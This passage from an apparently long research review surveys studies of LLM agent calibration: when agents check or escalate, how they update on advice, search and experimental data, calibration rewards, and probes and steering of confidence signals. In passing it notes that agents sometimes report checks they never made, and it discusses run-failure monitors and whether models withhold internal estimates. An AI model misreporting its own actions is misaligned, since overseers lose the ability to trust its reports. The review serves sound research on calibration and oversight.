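The same models sometimes ignored information when it didn't come from an explicit test, such as what they could learn about a partner by choosing how to divide the work. Relying on one adviser, for example, can show whether that adviser is any good, whereas using two at once may show only that at least one of them was right. Chu and Huang found seven tasks in which learning about a partner was worth a small initial cost. In one version of each task, the model could buy an audit, and in the other it could learn from how it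 divided the work. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven tasks, but when it had to learn from the work, it always chose the action with the lowest immediate cost.

Wang and colleagues built a program that recommends a check to agents with stored memories only if the result could change the decision enough to justify checking. In one experiment, they kept the memories and the proposed action fixed and varied only the loss from a mistake. The program made checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. A rule based only on how reliable a memory looks could not distinguish these cases, because the memories were the same in all of them.

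On simulated phone tasks, such as sending a message to a stored contact, the program spent 34% less on checks than a version that didn't adapt to earlier results. Neither version approved a harmful action, but the adaptive program let an action go ahead in only 44% of cases, which makes harm easier to avoid. The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Checking costs fell by 21%, but task success also fell, from 30.5% to 28%, and 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that the program had approved.

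### Giving the agent the probabilities

If agents make poor decisions about when to check because their probability estimates are wrong, giving them better estimates should improve those decisions. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* by putting explicit probabilities in Qwen3-8B's prompt before the agent acted.

Their simplest task had three boxes, one of which contained a prize. The agent could choose a box at once or look inside one first, but each look reduced the prize's value by a known factor. If one look leaves 80% of the prize, an agent that is already 90% sure of a box should choose it, because looking first could never earn more than 80%. The agent matched the researchers' optimal policy in 23% of trials when it wasn't told how likely each box was to contain the prize, and in 94% when it was. This comparison is a little unfair, since the agent can't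 calculate the best choice without those probabilities. It is more informative that the agent reached only 20% when it had the probabilities but its reasoning was turned off, which shows that it needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason about them.

In a second task, the agent answered questions about obscure facts and could look up a document first. A lookup reduced the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. The model's stated confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 0.029 by fitting a correction on separate questions, and then gave the agent the corrected probability. It looked up documents slightly more often (65% of questions, up from 61%), and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. The agent also became much more responsive to the size of the reduction in reward, looking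 up more documents when the reduction was small and fewer when it was large.

Chu and Huang also supplied exact probabilities in 24 of their partner scenarios. The effect was small because most choices were already right and the models made new mistakes when given the extra information. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. These numbers are small, and with only one response per decision, some of the changes may be random.

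Training can also produce the opposite, an agent that has the right rule but no good estimate of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then made almost no errors, even on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. If an agent like this were overconfident, it would apply the rule correctly to an inflated estimate.

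### Why the frequency of checking is a poor measure of doubt

How often an agent checks is not enough to show whether it is overconfident or unsure, because that rate can change completely while its confidence stays the same. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in every premise and faces the penalties given at the start of this section. It should never check if the penalty for checking is 2, and always check if it is 0.5. A very doubtful agent may also seldom check, because below 20% confidence it should decline without checking.

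The wording of the prompt can also have a large effect. You et al. added a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, which had no bearing on the score. Five of the seven models then asked the expert more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

Training can also make checking a fixed habit. In another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test individual features of the format or run its code to see whether it worked. After reinforcement learning, in which it practised the task and was rewarded for good results, the agent always tested first, even when running the code carried a relatively small penalty. An agent trained with estimated probabilities for each format varied its approach and received 3.5% more reward.

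*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a reason why training might produce such habits. If training rewards only right answers and doesn't penalize tool calls, the best policy is to call a tool even when it raises the chance of a right answer by just 0.01 percentage points. The paper also finds that models underestimate what they know, so some of their unnecessary calls may reflect real doubt. The number of calls alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

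A better measure is how an agent's checking changes with its confidence when the price of a check and the wording of the prompt stay fixed. Varying the price then shows whether the agent applies a sensible threshold for checking. Researchers should count checks from the agent's activity log, since agents sometimes report checks they never made.

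## How the information an agent relies on changes its certainty

A search, a test or a second opinion should change an agent's confidence, and a reliable source should change it more than an unreliable one. Information reliance is the weight an agent gives a source compared with the weight the source's reliability warrants. An agent that relies too heavily on weak information can become overconfident through estimation error, even if it reports its belief honestly.

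### How far a belief should move

Suppose an agent is 70% confident in one of two possible answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. The chance that the agent is right and the adviser wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The chance that the agent is wrong and the adviser right is also 0.21, so the agent should move to 50%. If the adviser had agreed, the agent should have moved up to 84%.

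This is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to write with odds. If *p* is the agent's confidence before the advice, *p′* its confidence afterwards and *a* the adviser's accuracy, then after a disagreement

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

If the adviser agrees, the last fraction is *a*/(1 − *a*) instead. An agent that starts out 90% confident should fall only to 79% when a 70%-accurate adviser disagrees, and an adviser who is right half the time shouldn't change the agent's confidence. With two options, the agent should switch to the adviser's answer only if its own confidence was below the adviser's accuracy.

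The rule assumes that the agent and the adviser make their mistakes independently. If they learned the same errors from the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the extreme case, an adviser that always gives the agent's own answer should leave the agent's confidence at 70%.

### Advice from another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this benchmark. The main subject, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then was told another model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the second model, which let them set both its answer and its accuracy. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities of its answer tokens, rescaled to fit its accuracy on other questions.

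In half of the conditions, the researchers showed Gemma its first answer when it made its final choice. In the others, they replaced that answer with "xx". They still knew how confident Gemma had been, but Gemma had no record of what it had chosen. Hiding a first answer this way would be impossible with people, because they remember their answers.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the benchmark, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

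Such ratios can be unstable when the benchmark changes little, but Gemma's choices also show that it switched too readily when an adviser disagreed. When the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%. This cutoff rose to 92% for advisers who were right 60% of the time and 96% for those who were right 70% of the time. The benchmark cutoffs for these advisers were 60% and 70%.

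Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models are especially sensitive to contradiction, but an agent that treats agreeing and contradicting advice alike could produce much the same pattern. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's initial leaning still counts after a tool or a user proposes an answer. On arithmetic, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.65, where a Bayesian would score 1, so they gave too little weight to their initial leaning.

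Suppose an agent gives its own view half the proper weight, in log-odds, and advice one and a half times the proper weight. It starts at 70% and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the two errors cancel and the agent moves to 84%, as it should. If the adviser disagrees, the errors add up and the agent falls to 30% instead of 50%, twice as far as it should. Special sensitivity to contradiction could also explain this pattern, but the two explanations differ for very confident agents. An agent with these weights that started at 95% would become slightly less sure after the adviser agreed, which special sensitivity to contradiction wouldn't predict.

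Gemma switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but some smaller models hardly respond to stated accuracy. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave two models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each with roughly 2 billion parameters, four-option questions with a suggested answer, and measured how often each model chose that answer over repeated attempts. When the source's stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the log-odds of choosing its answer should have risen by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 for the Qwen model and 0.40 for the Gemma model.

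The models leaned toward suggested answers even when the source was right only 25% of the time, which is chance with four options. On average they still did so, though less strongly, when the prompt attributed the suggestions to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Both models turned away from an option when a professor said it was wrong. So the models could use negative information stated in words, but made little use of a number that implied the same thing.

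### When the agent can see its own earlier answer

An agent also relies on its own earlier work, which usually stays in its context for the rest of the run. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 points above the benchmark and it never changed its answer. When the answer was hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched the benchmark. Rereading an answer adds no information about whether it is correct, so all 21 points are overconfidence.

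A visible answer also made Gemma more resistant to disagreement. Opposing advice changed its choice 85% of the time when its answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence, which offset much of its overreaction to criticism. After opposing advice, its confidence was 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and only 9 points too high when it was visible. An evaluation that tested only the visible condition might conclude that Gemma handled criticism fairly well. GPT-4o's two errors didn't offset each other in this way. Opposing advice changed its choice about equally often whether its answer was visible (84%) or hidden (88%).

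The effect depended on which model the prompt credited with the visible answer. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33% of the time, about as often as when no answer was shown (31%). This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own.

To test whether Gemma was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues had it pick the even number out of two, a task it could do perfectly. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the visible answer 75% of the time when it was wrong and 9% of the time when it was right, so it was not just copying, but it still kept an obviously false answer in about a quarter of cases. Those averages mix different kinds of advice, which may account for some of the errors it kept. The comparison also measures only Gemma's choices, not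 its confidence in the wrong answers.

An agent may be harder to mislead if it commits to an answer before it hears from others. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, tested one frontier model with false claims from another AI system. When the model couldn't check a claim, it adopted it in 54.2% of cases if it saw the claim first, and in 31.6% if it had already recorded its own answer. Liu treats the result as exploratory, and the prompts also differed in length. The Gemma experiments suggest that recording an answer first would also make an agent slower to abandon a bad first guess.

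### Overreaction to experimental data

Research agents have to interpret noisy results without being told how reliable each one is. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. Over ten rounds, the models chose experiments and saw the results, which came from published data. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best combination.

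The researchers didn't know the correct belief after each result, so they tested whether the agents' beliefs were consistent over time. A Bayesian agent doesn't expect its estimate to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it would already have adjusted the estimate. If an agent's high estimates tend to fall later and its low ones tend to rise, it has been overreacting to the results.

A second test compares how much an agent's belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. One measure of the uncertainty in a belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. For a Bayesian, the sum of the squared changes in belief equals, on average, the fall in this measure. If an agent jumps from 50% to 90% after one result and returns to 50% after the next, its squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but its uncertainty has not fallen.

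The models overreacted on both tests, whether the prompt gave the full chemical details or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

Errors in measuring beliefs can look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this, but their conclusion depends on the correction and on the second model's reading of the reasoning. As a check, they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two sets of beliefs correlated at 0.76.

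*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of the probabilities that models state for single hypotheses. It drew its hypotheses from real data on drugs, genes and disease. For example, a hypothesis might be that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol saw up to 16 results related to a hypothesis and gave a probability that it was true.

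The researchers then compared the size of each update with the outcomes. If an update doubles a model's odds for a hypothesis, such hypotheses should be true at double the odds. They summarized the match as a slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large in log-odds. The two frontier models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the slope of a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained with the Brier score.

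Despite these large updates, the frontier models' probabilities were too low on average. Starting low may have been reasonable, because half the hypotheses were true by design, a higher share than one might expect among claims of this kind. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

An agent can therefore be underconfident on average and still overreact to each new result. Training also produced the reverse gap between final forecasts and updates. Another trained version of Qwen had the best Brier score of all (0.177), but its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been.

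### Search and code execution

Advice and experimental results count for or against an answer, but an agent often has to work out what a tool's output implies. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search tool for factual questions with a code-running tool for maths problems, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For each tool, they tested the original model without it, the original model prompted to use it, and versions trained to use it through reinforcement learning.

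Tools can make an agent more accurate, which should raise its average confidence. The researchers held accuracy constant by comparing stated confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong. The table shows this confidence, with accuracy on the full question set in brackets.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% (16%) | 90% (34%) | 95% (43%) |
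| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% (19%) | 91% (22%) | 97% (27%) |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code | 97% (12%) | 92% (4%) | 87% (18%) |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code | 97% (16%) | 90% (6%) | 88% (20%) |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% (63%) | 91% (49%) | 89% (77%) |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Code that fails produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may think a page supports its answer because the page shares words with the question.

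However, the table doesn't show that search made the agent's calibration worse overall. An agent that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should become more confident in all of them when its accuracy rises. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points between the first and last versions, while confidence in wrong answers rose by 7. If the original model was about as confident on the other questions, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by around 72 points overall. The trained search agent's calibration error was 53 points, so its overconfidence probably shrank.

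Prompting the model to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers to MATH-500 by 6 points, but its accuracy fell by 15 points, so the overall gap between its confidence and its accuracy probably grew.

The experiment also used search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from the task's. Giving the same agent both tools on the same questions would help. Using a larger model would also help, since the original was already at least 86% confident in its wrong answers before it had any tool.

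### Rewarding search agents for calibrated confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. An existing method gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

An honest agent with a chance *p* of being right expects a reward of *p*². This gives it little reason to work on hard questions, since raising its chance of success from 0 to 20% adds only 0.04 to its expected reward. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. The agent became much better at recognizing its wrong answers, but part of that improvement came from giving more wrong answers.

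The researchers' own reward keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer always earns at least 1 point and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two weights equal the same number *β*, an honest agent expects *p* + *βp*², so going from no chance to 20% earns more than 0.2 points. The weights have to be equal for honesty to be the best policy. The agent's best report is

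$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

which equals *p* only when *β*₁ = *β*₂. If *β*₁ were twice *β*₂, an agent that believed it had a 50% chance would do best to report 67%, and training would teach it to inflate its confidence.

With this reward, the same model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%, slightly higher than with ordinary search training, and its calibration error fell to 0.303. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions it hadn't seen in training, calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Two other small models also became better calibrated, with little or no loss of accuracy. The reward helped less on hard maths problems. With code execution, calibration error on AIME 2024 fell from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still very large.

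### Fabricated evidence

Information can also change what an agent does while its stated confidence stays nearly the same. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models questions such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could reliably know. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and treated declining as the right response, because whether a price rises or falls over such a short period is close to a coin toss.

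The models committed in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw the current price and an earlier one, and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. But the average distance between their stated probabilities and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Aggarwal then tested whether the models were responding to the information in the panel or to its appearance. On a separate set of 24 market events, the models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When he replaced the technical indicators with real values from the wrong dates, the rate was 38.3%. When he also replaced the prices, leaving only the asset's name correct, the rate was 36.8%. In a smaller test with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

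The effect of the panels on these averages came mainly from the three Claude models, which share a developer. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4% of cases with the short panel, 63% with the full panel and 71% with false indicators, and the other two Claude models also responded strongly. Among the other models, two responded weakly, three committed nearly every time whatever information they were given, and four never committed, although most of the replies from one of those four were unreadable.

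A commitment in this study isn't necessarily overconfident. A model that replies "52%" to a question about a coin toss has given a reasonable estimate, and the prompt described committing as giving the client its best call. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The prompt also set no penalty for a bad call and no reward for declining, so the agent had no threshold for deciding when to commit. The study is better evidence that a panel makes models willing to answer than that it makes them certain.

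Even so, the models seemed able to detect that the questions were unpredictable. A prompt to judge predictability before acting reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long prompt to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could also read the panels. In a related experiment, they answered questions about a panel's contents almost perfectly.

Training had a similar effect, but the effect weakened when the response format left no room for reasoning. After Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers, it made no commitments on the original market questions. Without room for reasoning, one run of a variant trained on slightly fewer cases committed on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 points away from 50%.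 Under the same format, the models with the full training were 84% confident on answerable questions but right only 57% of the time. Their training examples had used only the probabilities 10% and 90%, which may have taught them to express high confidence.

### Do these errors share a cause?

One explanation is that an agent's certainty depends on how much evidence it has and how official that evidence looks, rather than how reliable it is. This fits the results for the false market panels, the search agents, and the small models that ignored a source's stated accuracy. In another example, Igoe and colleagues found that most models gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about a single gene.

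But appearance can't be the only thing that matters. When the market panel belonged to a different asset, commitment fell to 3.5%, below the rate with no panel. Running code also produces official-looking output, yet it lowered confidence in wrong answers. The stated source of a claim can also affect a model's certainty. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same new fact either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". With the second wording, their probabilities changed by 2 to 9 points less in 13 of 15 model set-ups.

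Another possibility is that models give too little weight to what they already believe, as Kawada and Kellis found. This would explain the overreaction to opposing advice and to experimental data. It doesn't explain why a visible first answer makes a model harder to move, unless the model treats that answer as new evidence. It also doesn't fit EvolveCast, a forecasting study that Jhang describes, in which models changed their probabilities too little after reading the news.

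The studies also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, Akke and colleagues used another model's reading of the reasoning, and Aggarwal's main result concerns whether the agent chose to answer. A visible first answer might raise a token probability without changing the confidence number the agent would state or the bets it would accept. For now, it is safer to conclude that there are several errors and that which one dominates depends on the task.

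One could test the first explanation directly by showing an agent the same search result several times. The copies add text but no information, so a Bayesian agent that recognized them as copies would not become more confident. In similar research that Jhang cites, models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible claim appeared several times.

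## Signals inside the model and the effects of training

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models stated or chose. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also study the internal activity that produces those statements and choices. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers. To build one, researchers collect activations from many questions, label each question with the fact of interest, such as whether the model's answer was right, and fit a weight to each number. For activations *h*, a common kind of probe predicts the probability

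$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the labelled examples. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about the label. The model may still make no use of that information, which was also the difficulty with the probes that predicted when a model needed a tool.

Steering tests whether activations affect behaviour by changing them. Researchers average the activations from cases where the model is confident, subtract the average from cases where it is unsure, and call the difference *v*. They then add *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, while the model works on a new question:

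$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model then behaves more confidently, something in *v* influences its behaviour, but it may not be confidence, because the two sets of cases may also differ in other ways.

### Confidence and abstention in four phases

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used both techniques to study when models decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

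In the first phase, the models had to answer each question, and the researchers recorded two kinds of confidence. Token confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For stated confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

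The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the others correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. When token confidence was 10 points higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. The standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or any measure of the question's wording. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

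GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its token confidence was 77%. This switching point was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma with a vector built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets did not differ in accuracy. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The extra answers it gave under high-confidence steering were right about half the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

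This is strong evidence that something in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of option 5, which was to abstain, so the vector might represent a general readiness to choose option 5. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so moving probability away from option 5 is almost the same as abstaining less often. A vector built from the first phase, which had no option 5, would be a cleaner test.

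In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its token confidence from the first phase (standardized effects of 1.03 and 1.09). None of the models applied the threshold exactly, and all four were too cautious by the standard of their own token confidence. A model that is 80% confident should answer at any threshold below 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%. The equivalent thresholds were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

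These models responded to thresholds far more than the models in the RiskEval experiments, which almost never abstained. One likely reason is that abstention was now a numbered option. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Gemma seldom abstained under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

### Why stated confidence predicted abstention

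Stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether the models' answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. Yet it improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token confidence and question difficulty. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² for free abstention from 0.153 to 0.215. For Gemma, stated confidence predicted abstention better than token confidence did.

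These results are compatible because a model's choice to abstain depends on how sure it is, whether or not that confidence is justified. If a student wrongly thinks she is bad at geography, her self-rating will predict which questions she skips, but it will be a poor guide to which ones she would get right. Similarly, stated confidence seems to carry some information about a model's belief beyond what token probabilities provide.

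Probes gave some support to this account. Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its token confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. The same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention. So Gemma doesn't seem to have been acting on hidden knowledge of which answers were wrong.

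Something other than confidence could also have linked the ratings to the abstentions. An oddly worded question, for example, might both lower a model's rating and make it abstain. The researchers controlled for wording with ten summary measures, but these captured only 23% of the variation between the questions. Even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the activations predicted abstention well (AUROC of 0.77), and nobody knows what this extra information is.

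Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma produces its stated confidence on trivia questions. Steering changed the rating when they applied it at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. Steering at the next token had no effect. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which Gemma was unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Gemma apparently assesses an answer as it finishes writing it, then retrieves that assessment when asked for a rating.

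The assessment also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

However, steering just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, even though a probe could read some of it there. This makes the abstention study's proposal that stated confidence and abstention draw on a shared state at that point less certain. The trivia questions had no answer options, which may explain the difference. Probes could also read confidence and correctness at several positions where steering had no effect, so a probe alone is weak evidence that a signal influences stated confidence.

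### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applied probes to agents that wrote shell commands, database queries or Python functions over up to ten turns. The agents ran on three small open coding models. After each run, the main probe averaged the activations from the end of every action except the final submission and used them to predict whether the run had succeeded. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best external signal, which summarized how token probabilities changed over the run.

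| Model | Shell: external | Shell: probe | Database: external | Database: probe | Python: external | Python: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.743 | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.575 | 0.704 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.698 | 0.650 | 0.726 | 0.788 | 0.645 | 0.784 |

The probe did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek's shell tasks, where another internal measure, based on how far the activations moved between steps, scored 0.727. But Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the agents how confident they were, so the results can't show that activations predict success better than stated confidence does. They also applied the probe to complete runs, so it's unclear how early it could have given a warning.

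Each agent attempted each task only once, so every comparison between a success and a failure involved two different tasks. The probe may therefore have detected hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task.

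In tests on two open models that had attempted each of 500 software tasks ten times, probes used early in a run could barely distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Early monitors in general had AUROC values of about 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, but stopping runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. For agents based on Llama 3, a predictor that used only visible behaviour improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but for an agent based on Qwen3-Coder it stayed at chance.

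Internal signals may be more useful for reasoning problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning added little to a measure of difficulty across all questions, but did separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

A probe that detects only difficulty could still help reduce overconfidence, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to stop a particular run. The target in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) suits that decision better. It requires confidence at each step to match the chance that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

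### Why confident wording may be the default

A model's activations may contain useful information about uncertainty that the model doesn't report. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked for the source of confident wording in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning turned off. In one of their stories, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is in the blue one, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one.

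The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain stories when it completed a sentence about the object, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high because the prompt asked for a score without an answer. Only a 5 counted as certain, but a model that was sure the story didn't settle the question might reasonably have given a 5.

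The researchers then used a tool that splits activations into components called features. Words such as "might" depended on a small set of features, while "is" had no comparable set. When the researchers amplified the 20 main uncertainty features to 2.5 times their normal strength, the model corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. Suppressing those features in stories the model had handled correctly cut its expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features made no difference. The model therefore seems to use confident wording by default, unless the uncertainty features are active enough.

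The same features affected abstention but hardly changed the scores. Amplifying them turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below 5. In the story experiments, Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the features only in cases where the model was known to have erred, so the results don't show whether amplifying them would also make the model hedge when a story settles the question. In a separate test of questions about probable and improbable events, amplifying the features made some answers less certain, but the most certain answers about probable events stayed that way.

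*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence ratings to a small group of model components that raise the rating largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Altering just ten of them greatly improved calibration. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas, which is further evidence that stated confidence leaves out useful information.

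When a probe predicts success from a model's activations better than the model's stated confidence does, the activations contain information that the stated confidence leaves out. This doesn't show that the model is withholding the information. The probe learned from many graded examples how to convert activations into a probability, and the model may never have learned to do this. A component that inflates every rating by the same amount, regardless of what the model stands to gain, would also be a reporting fault rather than a strategy. To show withholding, researchers would need evidence that the model acts on the better estimate while stating a different one, and that the difference depends on what the model gains from the report.

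### What models learn from confidence training

Training might recover some of the lost information. The calibration reward of Xuan and colleagues greatly reduced search agents' calibration errors, but a lower error doesn't show what a model has learned. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions. Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict the probability that the original model would assign to the right option.

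On topics left out of the training, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The first figure is based on stated confidence and the second on the probe's output, so some of the rise may come from the change of method.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the original model's answers. If *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) and *M* is the number of options,

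$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

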